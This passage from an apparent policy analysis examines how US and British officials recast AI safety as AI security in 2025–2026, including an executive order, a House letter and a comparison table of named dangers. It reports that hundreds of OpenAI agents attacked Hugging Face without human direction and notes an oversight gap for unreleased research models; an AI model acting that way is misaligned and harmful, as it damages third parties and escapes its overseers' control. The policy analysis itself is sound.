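New hacking abilities are the best single explanation for the three American cases because they account for the timing, the repeated references to Mythos and the sudden alarm of people who had dismissed earlier warnings. They can't explain the British name change, which came 14 months before Mythos.

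Real incidents mattered less than one might expect, because Hugging Face did not disclose the attack by AI agents until 16 July 2026, after all four decisions. The House members did mention news reports that unauthorised people had used Mythos through an outside contractor. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter of 31 July, called the larger attack a "historic inflection point" and asked for binding federal standards.

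Lost jobs and data centres caused the largest recent changes in public opinion. None of the four decisions addressed either issue, though both may have mattered indirectly. Casey Newton of Platformer, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks the backlash against data centres was putting Trump at odds with his own supporters. That would give him a reason to look tough on AI companies, and a security order lets him do so without promising jobs or cancelling construction. This explanation is plausible, but nobody in the administration has given it.

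Companies lobbied in more than one direction. Sacks told Trump about the industry's objections and delayed the executive order, and the House members modeled the framework they wanted on OpenAI's trusted-access schemes. Companies seem to have influenced whether rules would be voluntary more than whether officials worried about AI at all.

### Which dangers the security frame kept

The published texts show which dangers officials were willing to name once they spoke of security.

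| Danger | British statements, February 2025 | House letter, May 2026 | Executive order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, the main subject | Yes, the main subject |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Theft of American AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | In one passage | No | No |
| Bias | Only to exclude it | No | No |
| Lost jobs | No | No | No |

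The executive order is the narrowest. The National Security Agency will use a secret test of "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide which models the framework covers, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. In their letter, the House members did ask officials to watch for AI that can do AI research. Many advocates see this as a route to loss of control, but the members presented it as something that would make stolen models more dangerous. The letter does not mention extinction, although one signatory, Ted Lieu, had previously signed a statement on extinction from AI.

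The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) argues that this narrowing was a loss. Security usually means protection from an attacker, while safety also covers things that fail by themselves. The paper compares worrying only about misuse to checking who is flying an aeroplane but not whether the aeroplane is sound. The Center feared that AI could malfunction in power grids, in financial markets or on the battlefield. That fear looks better founded now that hundreds of OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face without any hostile person directing them. AI Now (2025) objected to the British change for a different reason. It said the institute was turning toward military uses of AI even though the models themselves have weaknesses that endanger national security.

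The loss was smaller in Britain than the new name suggests. Kyle had kept risks from the models themselves in the renamed body's remit, and he said other parts of his department would deal with bias. Still, researchers who study bias lost the attention of the government's best-known AI body.

Others think the narrowing made action possible. An administration that had mocked "doomers" accepted a review of AI models once it could describe the review as cyber defence, and 35 members of both parties agreed on seven detailed requests. Newton wished officials had taken the danger seriously earlier but wrote that he would settle for their doing so now. A government that learns to test models for hacking may also find it easier to test for other dangers. The shortened early-access period and the last-minute cancellation suggest that a broader or compulsory order would not have survived in May 2026.

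The security frame also affected how officials acted. They could stop a commercial product with a confidential letter, and they can keep the test for risky models secret. Members of Congress warned in a letter that the action against Anthropic might set a precedent for the whole industry (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Advocates who want the government to be able to halt dangerous models might welcome this power but should worry about how officials used it.

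The order also has an important gap for people who fear loss of control. The early access period comes just before a company shares a model with outside partners, but OpenAI never intended to release the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Even a company that fully cooperated with the new framework would have had no release date to count the 30 days from.
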